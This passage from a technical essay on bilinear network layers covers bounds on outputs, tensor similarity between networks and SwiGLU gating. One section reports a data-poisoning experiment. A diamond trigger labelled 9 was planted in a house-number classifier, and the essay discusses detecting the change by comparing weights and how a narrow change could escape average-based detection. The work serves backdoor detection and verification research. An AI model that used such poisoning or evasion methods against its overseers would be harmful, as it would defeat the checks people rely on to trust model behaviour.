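The hardness theorems concern algorithms that must work for every tensor of a given order, but a trained layer is a single tensor, and there is decent evidence that it may be an easy one. The digit classifiers need only about ten eigenvectors per class, and many directions in the language models need two. Even random weights, with as many hidden units as inputs, give an unfolding bound at most about three times the longest output. The layers of the story model are also too small to encode a hard graph by the simple construction. It uses one output per edge, so 512 outputs can encode at most 512 edges, and existing software easily finds the largest clique in a graph of that size.

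None of this proves that training produces weights in one of the tractable classes, and no theorem guarantees it. Low rank in each output direction isn't enough, because a graph layer has exactly two nonzero eigenvalues for every output and its norm still encodes the clique number. It would help if the layer as a whole had only a few important output directions. The correlations are also averages over text, while a certificate has to cover inputs that no text contains.

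Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out. This is easy for one output direction. If we keep the leading eigenvectors, dropping the rest changes the output by at most the largest discarded eigenvalue times |x|². For the whole output, the unfolding bound on the discarded part limits the change in the same way. Both bounds hold even if the weights don't have low rank, but they may then be too high to be useful.

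So for any particular layer the disagreement is about a number that we can estimate, the ratio of the best upper bound to the largest output found. The unfolding bound doesn't even require writing out the tensor, which for 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 134 million entries. The matrix

G = P[(WWᵀ) * (VVᵀ) + (WVᵀ) * (VWᵀ)]Pᵀ

has only 512 rows, and the unfolding bound is the square root of half its top eigenvalue. The top eigenvector is an output direction u, and the leading eigenvector of Q_u is an input to test. At worst the two values differ by a factor of √512, or 22.6. If they differ by a factor of 1.5, NP-hardness has cost us very little on that layer.

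Pearce and colleagues publish spectra for individual outputs but no such pair of bounds for a whole layer. Few people have worked on this. In their August survey, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) count only a handful of very recent works that analyse the multilinear structure of language models for its own sake.

*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) computes upper and lower bounds on the smallest margin of trained image classifiers near individual images, with a separate limit on the change to each pixel. The method splits the allowed region into pieces. On each piece, gradient search finds a margin that the network attains, which gives the upper bound, and a convex function that lies below the margin gives the lower bound. The splitting continues until the bounds show whether the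 prediction can change. These bounds were much tighter than those from interval arithmetic, but they apply only to small neighbourhoods, and splitting can take exponentially many steps in the number of pixels.

### Averages instead of maxima

Averages of polynomials over random inputs are much easier to compute than maxima. For symmetric matrices A and B, and an input x with independent standard Gaussian coordinates,

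the average of (xᵀAx)(xᵀBx) = tr A × tr B + 2 tr(AB),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Summing over the outputs gives the average dot product of the outputs of two bilinear layers. Dividing by the root-mean-square lengths of both outputs turns this into a cosine, which is 1 exactly when one layer is a positive multiple of the other.

This is the idea behind tensor similarity, which Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues introduced in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (May 2026). It needs no data, and it ignores differences in the weights that don't affect a layer's function, such as the order of the hidden units. For deeper networks, they carry a matrix like G from each layer to the next, which takes about seven matrix products per layer, even though the degree of the network doubles with each layer.

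As printed, the efficient recursion omits the term with the two traces, so it computes an inner product of weights, which differs somewhat from the Gaussian average. It also accounts only for symmetries within each layer. For example, a network that multiplies x₁x₂ by x₃x₄ and one that multiplies x₁x₃ by x₂x₄ both compute x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the recursion gives them a similarity of 0. So for two or more layers, a low value doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that accounting for every symmetry would require the full tensor, which is too large.

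The most relevant experiment planted a backdoor in a one-layer classifier of house numbers. In the training set, 10 per cent of the images carried a small black diamond and the label 9. The trained network classified 96 per cent of stamped images as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 per cent. The experiment then compared versions of the network saved before and after the change. Its score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher score means a clearer separation.

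| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Computing the last row requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without the trigger and traced it to the right class, but it needed a version of the model from before the attack for comparison.

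It could also have missed a narrower change. A network with 784 inputs and the single output |x|² gives 1 for every unit input. Adding (w·x)² for some unit vector w doubles the output at w, yet the Gaussian similarity between the old and new networks is 0.9999984. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a random input with 1,024 coordinates, (w·x)² exceeds ½ about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often as w·x does. That figure comes from a Gaussian approximation, and the exact distribution on the sphere gives about 10⁻⁹⁰. With either figure, random sampling would not find the inputs where the added term has a large effect.

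The average limits the maximum only weakly. Let s be the root-mean-square output length of a bilinear layer over unit inputs. The norm is at least s and at most s√(n(n + 2)/2). The upper bound holds because the sum of the squared tensor entries is at most half the Gaussian average of |f(x)|². At n = 784, the upper bound is 555 times the lower bound, compared with 28 times for the unfolding.

An exact alternative exists for the one-layer house-number classifier. The difference between the class 9 matrices before and after the attack is a symmetric matrix. Its extreme eigenvalues give the largest changes in the class 9 score over all unit inputs, and the corresponding unit eigenvectors are the inputs that produce those changes.

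Tensor similarity usually tracked the similarity of actual outputs in a toy task, even when the inputs weren't Gaussian. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared the two measures under nine distributions of four input numbers. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight of them. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, where one input was always −10 and many of the weights therefore had no effect on the answer.

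### Gates with another nonlinearity

Most deployed language models use the nonlinear function that bilinear layers omit. In the common SwiGLU layer, this function is t/(1 + e^(−t)), which isn't a polynomial. Softmax attention isn't polynomial either. The interaction tensor therefore doesn't describe these models exactly, and its norm doesn't bound their outputs.

A layer with two hidden units shows how much a bilinear layer and a SwiGLU layer with the same weights can differ. In the bilinear layer, the units compute x × x and x × (−x), which always add to zero, so the layer's tensor is also zero. SwiGLU applies Swish to the second factor of each product. The products then no longer cancel, and the layer computes x² tanh(x/2), which is about 0.46 at x = 1.

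Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by converting an existing model and by training new ones. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and made its layers bilinear by gradually flattening its gates to a constant during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with its gates intact. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models of about 500 million parameters from scratch. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference, and replacing softmax attention as well meant that the models needed about 4 per cent more training data to reach the same loss. Some normalisation steps in those models are still not polynomial.

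Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, keep a nonlinear gate but choose one that still lets them interpret the network's weights through eigenvectors. On the image data sets, the leading eigenvectors closely match those of a bilinear network, with cosines of about 0.95. On Fashion-MNIST their network was 86.2 per cent accurate, against 84.6 per cent for the bilinear one. Its eigenvectors can still be viewed as images, but its eigenvalues are no longer exact limits on its outputs and so cannot certify them.
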